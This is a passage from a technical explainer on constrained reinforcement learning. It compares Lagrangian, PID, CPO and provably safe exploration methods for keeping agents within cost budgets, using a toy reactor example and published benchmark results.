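| 100 | Always slow | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| 200 | Always standby | 0.99 | 0 |

All three controllers have an official budget of zero, and none meets it. The designer has in effect chosen a fixed penalty, which the constraint was supposed to avoid.

### A heated house with a budget of zero

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, observed this effect in a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels. A controller set a heat pump's power every 15 minutes to save energy while keeping the temperature in a band around 22.5 °C. The band extended 0.5 to 3 degrees on either side when people were at home and 3 to 10 degrees when they were out. The cost measured how far the temperature was outside the band rather than counting out-of-range states.

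They compared two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, and a planning controller that used a model of the house. Each had a version with a fixed penalty, for which they tested twelve weights from 0.02 to 2, and a version meant to enforce the band strictly. The strict learners adjusted λ with a budget of zero and a ceiling of 100. The strict planner used a fixed weight of 1,000. Liebeskind and colleagues also trained both learners with a fixed weight of 100, to compare them with the Lagrangian versions at the ceiling. They trained every learner five times from different random starts and tested it on three two-week periods outside the summer:

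| Controller | Energy, kWh per m² | Summed depth, degree-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| SAC, fixed weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, fixed weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC with adaptive λ | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, fixed weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, fixed weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| DDPG with adaptive λ | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| Planner, fixed weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
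| Planner, strict | 2.30 | 4.3 |

In all ten runs with an adaptive multiplier, λ ended at its ceiling of 100. Every policy had a positive expected cost because an episode could start outside the band and the house had no cooling. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the hard constraint had become a large fixed weight, and that the learners' extra energy use depended on the chosen ceiling.

Compared with a fixed weight of 2, the adaptive multiplier raised energy use by 33% for SAC and 30% for DDPG. It reduced the summed depth by 43% for SAC and 11% for DDPG, but the DDPG reduction is much smaller than the variation between DDPG runs. Improving comfort also took far more energy than it had at lower weights. Between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one degree-hour outside the band took at most 0.003 kWh per square metre. The change from a weight of 2 to the adaptive multiplier took 0.13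 kWh per square metre for each degree-hour avoided with SAC and 0.39 with DDPG.

The adaptive learners behaved somewhat differently from those with a fixed weight of 100. DDPG used about the same amount of energy in both versions, but its summed depth was more than twice as large with the adaptive multiplier. The tuning procedure may explain part of this. Liebeskind and colleagues considered only settings for the adaptive learners that caused no more discomfort than the conventional controller, then chose among them by energy use, so reducing discomfort further gave a setting no advantage.

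The strict planner used less energy than both adaptive learners and stayed closer to the band. It also had more information, including exact forecasts of the heat given off by occupants and their appliances, so the comparison does not show that planning is better in general. Treating the band strictly raised the planner's energy use by about 7%, so strict treatment need not raise it by 30%.

Counting out-of-band steps would not have solved the problem. With a budget of zero, capping the count is the same as capping the depth, because either total is zero only if the temperature never leaves the band. But at a high fixed penalty, penalising the count leads to different behaviour from penalising the depth. If the house is certain to be too cold for the next hour, heating it still reduces the depth, whereas an agent penalised for the count gains nothing from heating until the temperature can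 return to the band.

### What would a positive budget change?

If some policy can stay strictly under the budget, λ can fall again and settle at a finite value. Liebeskind and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that a budget limits the total number of out-of-range steps, which is a different specification from a requirement on every step. However, no controller can meet the per-step requirement in a house that sometimes starts outside the band.

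In the study, SAC with a fixed weight of 2 averaged 13 degree-hours outside the band over two weeks and used 25% less energy than SAC with the adaptive multiplier. If 13 degree-hours were an acceptable budget, a Lagrangian method that worked well should find a multiplier near 2 and save about as much energy. This is a rough estimate from the published averages, since the study did not test a positive budget.

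The designer would have to set the budget above the unavoidable cost, or λ would still rise to its ceiling. The study also applied a discount factor of 0.99 per 15-minute step to the cost, so a deviation one day later has only 38% of the weight of one now. The designer would therefore have to convert a budget of 13 degree-hours over two weeks to a different number for the discounted constraint, or update λ using an undiscounted estimate.

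*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with positive budgets, λ peaked on average at 25% to 46% of its ceiling and then declined slowly. The tasks were navigation and speed control, with budgets ranging up to 15 or 50. The ceiling was the highest value, in a test of fixed penalties, up to which agents kept more than 75% of the reward they earned without a penalty. Because the reported peaks are averages, some runs may still have reached the ceiling.

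*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) instead sets the tolerance as a probability, requiring at least a given share of episodes to have no out-of-range states. Its method calculates the confidence that the agent meets this requirement. It gives more weight to reward when confidence is high and to safety when it is low, so the weight on safety can fall as well as rise. If all success rates are considered equally likely at first, 100 episodes without an out-of-range state give 99% confidence that the true share is at least 95%, but only 64% confidence that it is at least 99%.

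## Why do agents still take unsafe actions while they learn?

An agent that learns under a cap on out-of-range steps still takes unsafe actions for several reasons, one of which is that the cap permits some. Ray and colleagues allowed 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode in the Safety Gym tasks, and most of their training runs lasted 10 million steps. A run that met the limit throughout could still contain 250,000 unsafe steps.

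The agent also has to learn which actions are unsafe, and a cost of 0 or 1 gives it no warning as it approaches a limit. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that an agent without prior information will probably break its constraints as it explores. The reactor's agent can compare the risks of its two settings only by leaving the band, which happens on average after 5 in-band steps on the fast setting and 50 on the slow one. Ray and colleagues add that algorithms that don't store past experience must keep having unsafe events to learn about them.

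Exploration makes an agent take actions that it estimates to be worse. Suppose the reactor's agent has settled on the slow setting but still picks a setting at random in a quarter of its in-band steps. It then runs fast in 12.5% of all in-band steps, and its out-of-band steps rise from 1.96 to 4.1 per 100.

Noisy counts can hide an overrun. On the fast setting, the reactor has 10 or fewer out-of-band steps in about 2% of 100-step rounds, so the agent appears to meet its budget in those rounds.

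Finally, a penalty changes what the agent prefers but does not forbid any action. At λ = 4.8, the reactor's agent prefers the slow setting. If the yield of a fast step rose from 2 to 2.1 units, the agent would switch back to the fast setting.

### How late the penalty arrives

A Lagrangian method raises λ only after the agent has exceeded the budget, so it needs overruns to find the right penalty. Suppose the reactor's agent trains in rounds of 100 steps and always uses the best setting for the current λ. λ starts at 0, and after each round it changes by 9 times the overrun rate, which is the share of out-of-band steps minus 0.1. A fast round then raises λ by 0.6 and a slow round lowers it by 0.72. Ignoring noise, training goes as follows:

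| Round | λ during the round | Setting | Expected out-of-band steps so far | Allowed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 17 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.8 | Fast | 67 | 40 |
| 8 | 4.2 | Fast | 133 | 80 |
| 9 | 4.8 | Slow | 135 | 90 |
| 10 | 4.08 | Fast | 152 | 100 |
| 11 | 4.68 | Slow | 154 | 110 |
| 12 | 3.95 | Fast | 171 | 120 |

The agent stays on the fast setting for eight rounds, until λ passes the critical multiplier of 14/3. By then it has had about 133 out-of-band steps, compared with a budget of 80. It then switches back and forth between the two settings.

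The later rounds average 10 out-of-band steps per 100, but they never make up for the early excess. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals 9 times the sum of all past overrun rates, or 0.09 times the number of excess steps so far. An agent whose λ stays near 14/3 therefore has a permanent excess of about 52 steps.

A larger step size reduces the excess. With a factor of 90 instead of 9, a single fast round takes λ to 6, and the excess never goes above 7 steps. But each chance out-of-band step then moves λ by 0.9, so λ fluctuates with the noise.

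Starting λ higher also helps, if the designer knows roughly where to start. From λ = 20, the reactor's agent would run slow for 22 rounds and make about 825 units less than with the best mixture. Mani and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated robots. A higher starting multiplier reduced failures during training, but the agents also performed their tasks less well. They attribute part of this drop in performance to the lasting influence of early experience. On small maps of an island surrounded by water, an agent that had been penalized for falling in ended up stepping back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When they gave the agent its distance from the water, it learned to reach the goal.

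The delay is hard to avoid because convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods have relied on the multiplier λ changing more slowly than the policy (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*). The agent may therefore use many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

### Why λ and the cost oscillate

Most learning agents change their policy gradually instead of jumping to the best one for the current λ. This does not remove the swings. Let u be the difference between the reactor's current probability of choosing fast and the best value of 0.51, and let v be the difference between λ and 14/3. When λ is too high, the agent shifts towards slow, and when the agent runs fast too often, λ rises. For small differences:

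du/dt = −a · v and dv/dt = b · u

The positive constants a and b depend on the two learning rates. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²u/dt² = −ab · u, the equation of a pendulum without friction. The count therefore swings above and below the budget indefinitely. λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the count, just as the count falls back to the budget, so the agent keeps becoming more cautious when it no longer needs to.

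Stooke and colleagues observed this quarter-cycle delay in a simulated four-legged robot and recognised it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. In many problems, the curvature of the reward and the cost damps the oscillations somewhat. The reactor has no such damping, because at λ = 14/3 every mixture of slow and fast has the same value.

Their remedy is the PID controller, which engineers have long used to regulate temperatures and speeds. It sets λ from three quantities:

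λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

- Δ is the latest count minus the budget.
- I is the running sum of Δ, which the method keeps at or above zero.
- ∂ is the rise in the count since the previous round, or zero if the count fell.

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each response. With K_P = K_D = 0, only the accumulated overrun matters, as in the ordinary method. The proportional term K_P · Δ raises λ as soon as the count exceeds the budget and lowers it as soon as the count falls below. In the reactor it adds K · u to v, where K is K_P times the effect of u on the count, and the equation becomes:

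d²u/dt² + aK · du/dt + ab · u = 0

The middle term damps the swings until they die out. The derivative term K_D · ∂ responds to a rising count before the count reaches the budget. The integral term is still necessary because only it can hold λ at 14/3 once the count equals the budget and stops changing.

Damping works only if the policy can settle on a mixture of slow and fast. An agent that always jumps to the best setting for the current λ would keep alternating between the two, even under PID control.

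Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym tasks and added up the overruns of all the policies used in training. In all four tasks they studied in detail, a proportional term reduced this total over a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed the swings, but at high values λ jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. In one task, the derivative term prevented the initial overshoot and slowed the count's approach to the limit, which would give an operator more time to intervene.

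The right PID settings depend on the units of the reward. If the reactor's product were measured in tenths of a unit, the critical multiplier would be ten times as large, and the same settings would respond too weakly. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training was then almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

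### Limiting each update

Constrained Policy Optimization is designed to keep every policy within the budget, including those used during training, by changing the policy only a little at a time.

Small changes help because similar policies have similar counts. Suppose that in every state the old and new policies choose the same action except with probability α. The chance that their runs have diverged by step t is then at most αt, and once they have diverged, the new policy can have at most one more out-of-band step per time step than the old one. Over an episode of T steps, this gives:

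expected count of the new policy ≤ expected count of the old policy + α(1 + 2 + … + T)

For T = 100 and α = 0.0001, the last term is about 0.5. This simple bound is very cautious. Constrained Policy Optimization gets closer by predicting the new policy's cost from data collected under the old one. The possible error of that prediction grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. In the practical algorithm, each update works like this:

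1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost, along with the direction in which each parameter moves the reward and the cost.
2. Choose the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the budget and the KL divergence below a fixed limit.
3. If no such change exists, take a recovery step, which reduces the cost as much as the KL limit allows and ignores the reward.

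The bound holds for exact costs, but the algorithm has only estimates. Suppose the reactor's agent chooses fast with probability 0.4, which gives 8.4 out-of-band steps per 100. With exact costs, the algorithm would raise this probability to 0.504, which gives 9.97 out-of-band steps per 100, just within the budget. But an estimate from 1,000 steps of data has a standard error of about 0.8 per 100. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the agent raises the probability to 0.56 and exceeds the budget, with 10.7 out-of-band steps per 100. An agent that aims exactly at the budget will exceed it after roughly half of its updates.

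The algorithm also replaces the true reward and cost with straight-line approximations. In the reactor, the resulting error is tiny and in the safe direction. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Safety-Gymnasium* that such approximations can occasionally produce inappropriate updates in larger problems.

### What the benchmarks found

Safety Gym was an early large test of these methods. A wheeled, legged or very simple robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards whose layout changed every episode. Ray and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps, or 100 million for the four-legged robot, and repeated each run three times.

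Constrained Policy Optimization did poorly on safety. Its final policies exceeded the limit by 59% of the amount that PPO's did, though PPO is a standard algorithm that ignored the cost. Its rate of unsafe steps over all of training was 65% of PPO's. For TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines an adaptive penalty with small policy updates, these figures were 1.8% and 26.5%. But Constrained Policy Optimization earned more reward, 78% of PPO's compared with 33% for TRPO-Lagrangian. With the four-legged robot, the two Lagrangian methods earned almost no reward.

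Ray and colleagues attribute Constrained Policy Optimization's constraint violations to approximation errors and infer that their tasks were harder than earlier ones. They also left out a component of the original method that predicts failures, and this omission may have affected the results.

Ji and colleagues extended Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. Some of their tasks use a target band directly. In one, a robotic hand throws a ball to another hand while a joint of its forefinger must stay between −10 and 10 degrees, and each step outside this range costs 1. Their main comparison of single agents covers 20 navigation tasks and 6 tasks with a speed limit, again with a budget of 25 per episode. The number of tasks in which the final policy exceeded the budget was:

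| Method | Navigation tasks, of 20 | Speed tasks, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 1 |
| PPO with PID control of λ | 11 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 2 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 12 | 0 |

The speed tasks involve much less randomness, which probably explains why the methods did better there. Ji and colleagues also found that, during training, PID control reduced the time agents spent far above the budget, and Constrained Policy Optimization oscillated less than PPO-Lagrangian. But final policies exceeded the budget in more navigation tasks with PID control than with the plain multiplier, so less oscillation during training evidently does not ensure that the final policy stays within the budget.

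### Costs over the whole of training

An agent can take more unsafe steps than another during training and still end with the safer policy. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) trained agents to approach the centre of a circular forbidden area, with a budget of 5 unsafe steps per 50-step episode. In one version, an agent using SAC-Lagrangian, which also learns from stored experience, finished training at 3.3 unsafe steps per episode, while one using Constrained Policy Optimization finished at 7.0. Over the million steps of training, however, the SAC-Lagrangian agent took about 200,000 unsafe steps and the other took about 120,000, both more than the 100,000 the budget would have allowed.

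Eckel and colleagues argue that the total is not enough either, because it doesn't distinguish one long excursion from many short ones. They measure the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode, and average it over the worst 10% of training rounds. For Constrained Policy Optimization on a hopping robot with a speed limit, this share fell from 79% in the first third of training to 18% in the last. For SAC-Lagrangian, it rose from 61% to 97%. Methods that learn only from fresh experience usually had their longest unsafe runs early, but not always. With some algorithms, an operator who supervises only the start of training could therefore miss the worst period.

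Mani and colleagues tried to reduce the cost of training by giving the agent a warning. A second neural network learns from past experience how many steps usually pass between a given state and the next unsafe one, and the agent receives this prediction as part of its state. They tested it on a robotic hand that must not drop a pen, a simulated car that must not collide, and a Safety Gym task with a budget of 10 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode:

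| Method | Pen failures in training | Driving cost in training | Unsafe steps per 100 in training, Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 6,667 | 2,715 | 1.61 |
| The same, with warning | 4,797 | 1,997 | 1.49 |
| TRPO with PID control | 6,629 | 2,471 | 1.09 |
| The same, with warning | 5,311 | 2,001 | 1.07 |
| Sauté RL | 9,100 | 10,170 | 1.08 |
| The same, with warning | 6,316 | 8,682 | 1.05 |

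PID control did much better than Constrained Policy Optimization in the Safety Gym task, keeping the rate over the whole of training within 9% of the budget of 1 per 100. It made almost no difference in the pen task. Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state, did well in Safety Gym but badly in the other two tasks. Mani and colleagues suspect that the remaining budget gave the agent no useful information in those tasks until the first failure.

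The warning reduced the total number of failures in every case and raised the reward. But the network has to learn from unsafe events too, and thousands of failures remained.

### A budget of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive budget is the wrong goal when an unsafe step is catastrophic. Even one collision with a person is unacceptable, so a limit of 25 is a setting of the algorithm, not a safety requirement. To test the effect of a budget, they gave existing methods a limit of 15 instead of zero. In the easier tasks, the agents became less safe by roughly the amount the limit allowed, without earning much more reward. In the harder tasks, they earned somewhat more reward and were clearly less safe.

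Their argument has less force where an out-of-band step only spoils some product.

Existing methods work poorly when the budget is zero. In Constrained Policy Optimization, many of the updates are then recovery steps, which ignore the reward, and the agent can get stuck as a result. Suppose the only productive route passes a junction where the correct turn is safe and the wrong turn is not. An untrained agent sometimes turns the wrong way, so going to the junction more often raises the expected cost. Recovery steps only reduce that cost, so they cannot make the agent go there more often, and it never learns to take the route and turn correctly.

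SB-TRPO, the method of Wagner and colleagues, calculates the largest cost reduction that a small change of policy could achieve, then requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of it, 75% in their main tests. The rest of the change can go towards increasing reward. They prove that in a finite problem with exact calculations, the cost never rises from one update to the next and converges to the lowest possible value, but the early policies may still be very unsafe.

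They trained each agent for 20 million steps and measured the last 50 episodes. Two of the tasks show the range of results:

| Method | Car circling: episodes with no unsafe step | Reward | Robot reaching goals: episodes with no unsafe step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 2.4 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 8.7 | 47% | 2.8 |
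| PPO with PID control | 91% | 1.3 | 81% | −2.3 |

SB-TRPO offers the best compromise in both tasks, but almost a third of its episodes in the second task were still unsafe at the end of training. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradients limit all of these methods. They recommend additional safeguards when the policy is in use, but do not address safety during training.

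### Responding faster to a new penalty

Many agents learn to predict the total of r − λc, so each change in λ makes their predictions out of date. This adds to the delay in λ itself. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) presents SafeDSR, an agent that avoids this added delay. SafeDSR predicts which features of the environment it will encounter after each action, calculates the future reward and cost from these features, and applies λ only when it chooses an action. A new λ therefore takes effect at once, and if an obstacle moves, the agent can start by relearning only the costs.

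They tested it in simulated mazes where each step in a forbidden area costs 1 and the budget is 5 per trip. They counted how many trips reached the goal during 500,000 steps of training, and how many of those stayed within the budget. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Method | One room: trips to the goal | Within budget | Two rooms: trips to the goal | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
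| SafeDSR | 6,632 | 3,807 | 3,534 | 2,147 |
| SafeDQN, which predicts r − λc | 15,933 | 8,139 | 1,756 | 469 |
| PPO with PID control | 7,308 | 5,435 | 23 | 0.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25,727 | 1,094 | 8,856 | 5 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 7,735 | 2,753 | 43 | 4 |

PID control gave a high share of safe trips in one room. In two rooms, its agents often got stuck in corners because they had learned to avoid the forbidden area too strongly. SafeDSR was the only method that regularly found a safe route there. In three rooms, it made 645 trips within the budget, while no other method averaged more than three such trips.

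Training was still far from safe. In one room, even SafeDSR exceeded the budget on more than 2,800 successful trips, not counting trips that never reached the goal. This was partly deliberate. Girstl and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first 100,000 steps to encourage exploration, and even after that the agent chose a random action a quarter of the time. In three rooms, the final cost averaged 26 per trip, mostly because of a few very bad runs. The average over the middle half of the runs was 5.8, still slightly above the budget. The comparison also favours SafeDSR, because Girstl and colleagues tuned it for this work and ran most of the other methods with default settings.

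### Does training in simulation solve the problem?

If the reactor's agent learned in a simulator, its 52 excess steps would waste only computing time. Wagner and colleagues assume training in a simulator, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that most successes of reinforcement learning have depended on it.

The argument fails where no sufficiently accurate simulator exists. Ray and colleagues expected this to be common for very complex systems and for those that interact with people, so they predicted that more training would move to the real world. Ji and colleagues also caution that results from their simulated tasks may not carry over to complex real applications.

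Even a small error in the simulator can eliminate the safety margin. Suppose the fast setting takes the reactor out of the band with probability 0.2 in the simulator but 0.25 in the plant. The mixture that produces exactly 10 out-of-band steps per 100 in the simulator then produces 12 per 100 in the plant. Correcting this requires either a better simulator or further learning in the plant, where exploration and noisy counts again have real consequences.

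Carrying over λ as well as the policy at least avoids restarting λ from zero. In this example it also makes the agent cautious at first. The real plant's critical multiplier is about 3.4, so an agent that starts at λ = 14/3 and uses the best setting for each λ will run slow until λ falls to that value.

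## Can the cap be guaranteed throughout learning?

The algorithms in the previous section reduce overruns during training, but in practice none of them keeps every policy within the budget. Theorists have proved that some other algorithms keep every policy within it with high probability. Most of these proofs are for tabular problems, where there are few enough states and actions for the agent to keep separate statistics on each combination. Most also assume the designer has a safe policy for the agent to start from.

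### How theory scores learning

Suppose the agent runs K episodes, with policy π_k in episode k, and let R* be the highest expected reward of any policy that meets the budget. Theory papers score the run with these totals over all episodes:

- reward regret: Σ (R* − R(π_k))
- total overrun with cancellation: max(0, Σ (C(π_k) − d))
- total overrun without cancellation: Σ max(0, C(π_k) − d)

If the reactor runs fast for one 100-step episode and slow for the next, its expected counts are about 16.7 and 1.96, against a budget of 10 per episode. They total 18.6, below the 20 allowed, so the total overrun with cancellation is zero. Without cancellation it is 6.7, because the second episode's low count cannot offset the first episode's overrun. Regret has a similar weakness, because the fast episode lowers it by about 31 units by earning more than any policy within the budget could.

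Cancellation is acceptable if the harm averages out, as with a yearly allowance for scrap. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives automated anaesthesia as a case where harm does not average out, because a few severe episodes can do irreversible harm.

The theorems describe how fast these totals grow with K. If regret grows in proportion to √K, running a million episodes instead of 10,000 multiplies the total by 10 but divides the average per episode by 10.

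In this literature, "zero constraint violation" means zero overrun, so the process can still leave the band. Over 1,000 reactor episodes, a run with zero overrun can have an expected 10,000 out-of-band steps, all within the budget.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

An agent that uses only policies it can show to be safe may never learn much, because an action it has not tried always looks risky. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, address this by assuming the best about rewards and the worst about costs. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts from a safe policy whose expected cost c₀ is known and below d. With S states, A actions and h steps per episode, each episode goes as follows:

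1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. For each state, action and time in the episode, calculate an uncertainty β = √(Z/n). Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action there, and Z grows only logarithmically with K.
3. Add (1 + hS)β to each estimated cost. The 1 covers errors in the cost itself, and hS covers errors in the transition probabilities, which can affect the cost of all later steps.
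4. Add a larger multiple of β to each estimated reward.
5. If the safe policy's raised cost is at least (d + c₀)/2, run the safe policy. Otherwise, use a linear program to find the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most d, and run that.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all estimates stay within their error bounds throughout training. In that case, a policy's raised cost is never below its true cost, so every policy the agent runs meets the budget.

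The raised rewards keep the agent exploring, because a rarely tried action gets a large bonus and the agent uses it as often as the raised costs allow. The raised costs may rule out the best policy, and the bonus must also make up for that. Liu and colleagues prove that it does by mixing the best policy with the safe one until the mixture's raised cost is within the budget. The mixture earns less reward than the best policy, but its bonus is at least as large as the difference.

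They show that regret grows at most in proportion to h³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀), ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as K grows. The guarantee is for tabular problems, and they report no experiments.

The error bounds are extremely conservative. For the reactor with 100-step episodes, the slow setting as the safe policy and δ = 1%, the formulas keep the agent on the slow setting for more than a billion episodes, or over 200,000 years at one step per minute.

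In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept choosing the safe policy for very long periods. Their own algorithm, DOPE, is also optimistic about the transition probabilities. After an initial period on the safe policy, it chooses a policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. This could make a policy look safer than it is, so the amount DOPE adds to the costs also covers the largest error this choice could cause. DOPE's error bounds are narrower when a transition is nearly certain, as it is on the slow setting. Partly for this reason, the condition that lets the agent leave the slow setting holds after about 16 million episodes, which is about 70 times fewer than with OptPess-LP but still far too many for a real plant.

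DOPE's guarantee is also tabular, and its regret bound is lower by a factor of √S. Bura and colleagues tested it on small simulated problems. In one, a wireless base station sends video to a device and may use its fast service in at most 5 of 10 steps on average, which is a counting constraint. DOPE and OptPess-LP both stayed within the budget. DOPE's regret slowed to the predicted √K growth, while OptPess-LP had not yet explored enough to do so. A method that was optimistic about costs learned fastest but substantially exceeded the budget.

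### What the safety margin costs

The regret bounds of both algorithms contain the factor 1/(d − c₀), so they are larger when the safe policy is close to the limit. The reactor's slow setting leaves about 8 of the 10 permitted steps unused. If the only known safe policy used 9, the margin would be 1 and the regret bound would be about 8 times as large. The bound on DOPE's initial period grows with the square of this factor, so it would be about 65 times as large.

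In the tests of Bura and colleagues, however, less cautious safe policies led to slightly lower regret, probably because a less cautious policy usually earns more while the agent has to use it. The margin affects how soon the agent can explore, but the reward of the starting policy matters too.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) use the margin more directly in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent pursues several objectives, such as efficiency and energy consumption, with weights the designer can choose before or after exploration. At the start of each episode, it randomly picks either a new policy or the safe one. It picks the safe policy with a probability high enough to keep the average within the budget even if the new policy is as bad as the data allow.

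Before the agent has any data, a new policy might keep the reactor out of band for all 100 steps of an episode. If the agent chooses the slow setting instead with probability ψ, the expected count stays within the cap when 100(1 − ψ) + 1.96ψ ≤ 10, which requires ψ to be at least 0.92. The agent can then try the new policy in 8% of episodes and still meet the cap on average, but the reactor could be out of band for the whole of each of those episodes. A plant that cannot tolerate this needs a cap on every episode, not just on the average.

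Li and colleagues prove that every policy meets the constraints with high probability and that the final policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. If a safe policy is known but its cost is not, the agent first runs that policy repeatedly to measure the cost. If no safe policy is known, overruns can occur while the agent first searches for one, but their total has a fixed bound. The guarantees cover only the tabular case, and Li and colleagues list only theoretical contributions.

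### Other ways to use prior knowledge

**Lyapunov functions.** The method of Chow and colleagues, whose counting constraint appeared earlier, gives each state a share of the budget. L(x) is the expected future count from state x under a safe policy, plus a small allowance for each remaining step. The allowance uses up the rest of the budget, so L equals d at the start. A new policy is acceptable if, in every state x:

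cost of this step + expected L at the next state ≤ L(x)

Adding these inequalities over an episode shows that the expected count is at most d. The new policy then becomes the safe policy for the next round.

In the reactor, starting from the slow setting, the first round lets the controller choose fast with probability 0.46, which gives 9.3 out-of-band steps per 100. The second round raises the probability to 0.50, close to the best value of 0.51. The calculation requires a safe policy and the transition probabilities. Chow and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds. For larger problems they estimate L with neural networks, which makes the guarantee approximate.

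**AlwaysSafe**, a method by Simão, Jansen and Spaan, suits processes whose safety-relevant part can be modelled separately. If the designer knows the reactor's chances of leaving the band but not its yields, the agent can calculate before its first step that choosing fast with probability 0.51 meets the budget, and only has to learn whether doing so is worthwhile. Bura and colleagues note that AlwaysSafe prevents overruns but has no regret bound. In their test on a three-state problem, it stayed within the budget, but its regret did not slow to √K growth.

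**Log barriers.** A log-barrier method changes the objective to

R(π) + η log(d − C(π))

where η is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls without limit as the expected count approaches the budget. Its gradient acts like a penalty of η/(d − C) per out-of-band step, which rises before the budget runs out, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian method raises λ only after an overrun.

If R and C are the reactor's long-run averages and η = 0.01, this penalty reaches the critical value of 14/3 at 9.8 out-of-band steps per 100. The best policy stays at that rate and earns 0.01 units less per step than the best mixture. The agent needs a starting policy strictly within the budget and a bound on how quickly the expected count can change, to keep each update small enough not to cross the limit.

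Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply a log barrier to language models. The reward is helpfulness, and the constraints require minimum levels of harmlessness. The agent observes only people's yes-or-no judgements, not numerical values for either. It estimates a gradient by running slightly altered versions of its policy and having people compare the responses, so the altered versions must be safe too.

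Their method cautiously estimates the distance to each limit, and each update uses up at most half of it. They prove that, with high probability, every policy stays within the constraints, including the altered ones. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions but allows policies with shared parameters as well as tabular ones. The method needs a large amount of data. When the permitted error is small, halving it takes about 64 times as many responses and 256 times as many human judgements.

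Chen and colleagues tested the log-barrier method on a problem with six states and three constraints. None of its policies broke a constraint in ten runs of 2,000 updates at either of two noise levels. About two thirds of the policies from a Lagrangian method did. They also trained eight parameters added to a language model, using simulated human judges. By their estimates, every policy from the log-barrier method stayed within the limit, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. The Lagrangian method raised helpfulness to 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were over the limit.

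### Learning without a known safe policy

An agent with no prior knowledge cannot be sure of avoiding every out-of-band step. Suppose two plants with two valves each look identical at first. Opening the left valve takes the process out of band in one plant, and opening the right valve does so in the other. An agent that has to open a valve has no data to guide it, so its choice is wrong in one of the plants. If it chooses at random, it is still wrong in at least one of them with probability at least 50%. If the process then stays out of band for long enough, the policy exceeds even a positive budget.

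The second algorithm of Liu and colleagues allows some early overruns. It needs to know that some policy has an expected cost of c₀, but not which policy. In episode k, it lowers the budget by a margin roughly proportional to 1/√k and adjusts a multiplier as a Lagrangian method does. The total overrun with cancellation then stays below a constant, however long training lasts. The proof compares the sum of the margins over all episodes with the sum of the errors, so a later episode below the budget can make up for an earlier one above it. The algorithm is tabular, and Liu and colleagues report no experiments with it.

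Without cancellation, the margin has to cover the error within each episode. FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, therefore reduces the margin more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^(−1/6). It also adds a bonus for random actions and discourages large multipliers, which damps oscillations that could exceed the margin. Zuo and colleagues prove that the total overrun without cancellation is nearly constant, growing at most with powers of log K. The agent does not need to be given a safe policy, but the designer must know how far below the budget some policy can stay.

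With this protection, regret (also measured without cancellation) can grow as fast as K^(5/6). Halving the average regret per episode may then take 64 times as many episodes, compared with 4 times as many if regret grew as √K.

The guarantee is limited to tabular problems. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions, where it had almost no overrun while two other Lagrangian methods oscillated. But they multiplied the margin by 0.00001 to avoid excessive caution, so the tests support the algorithm's design but not the margins that the proof requires.

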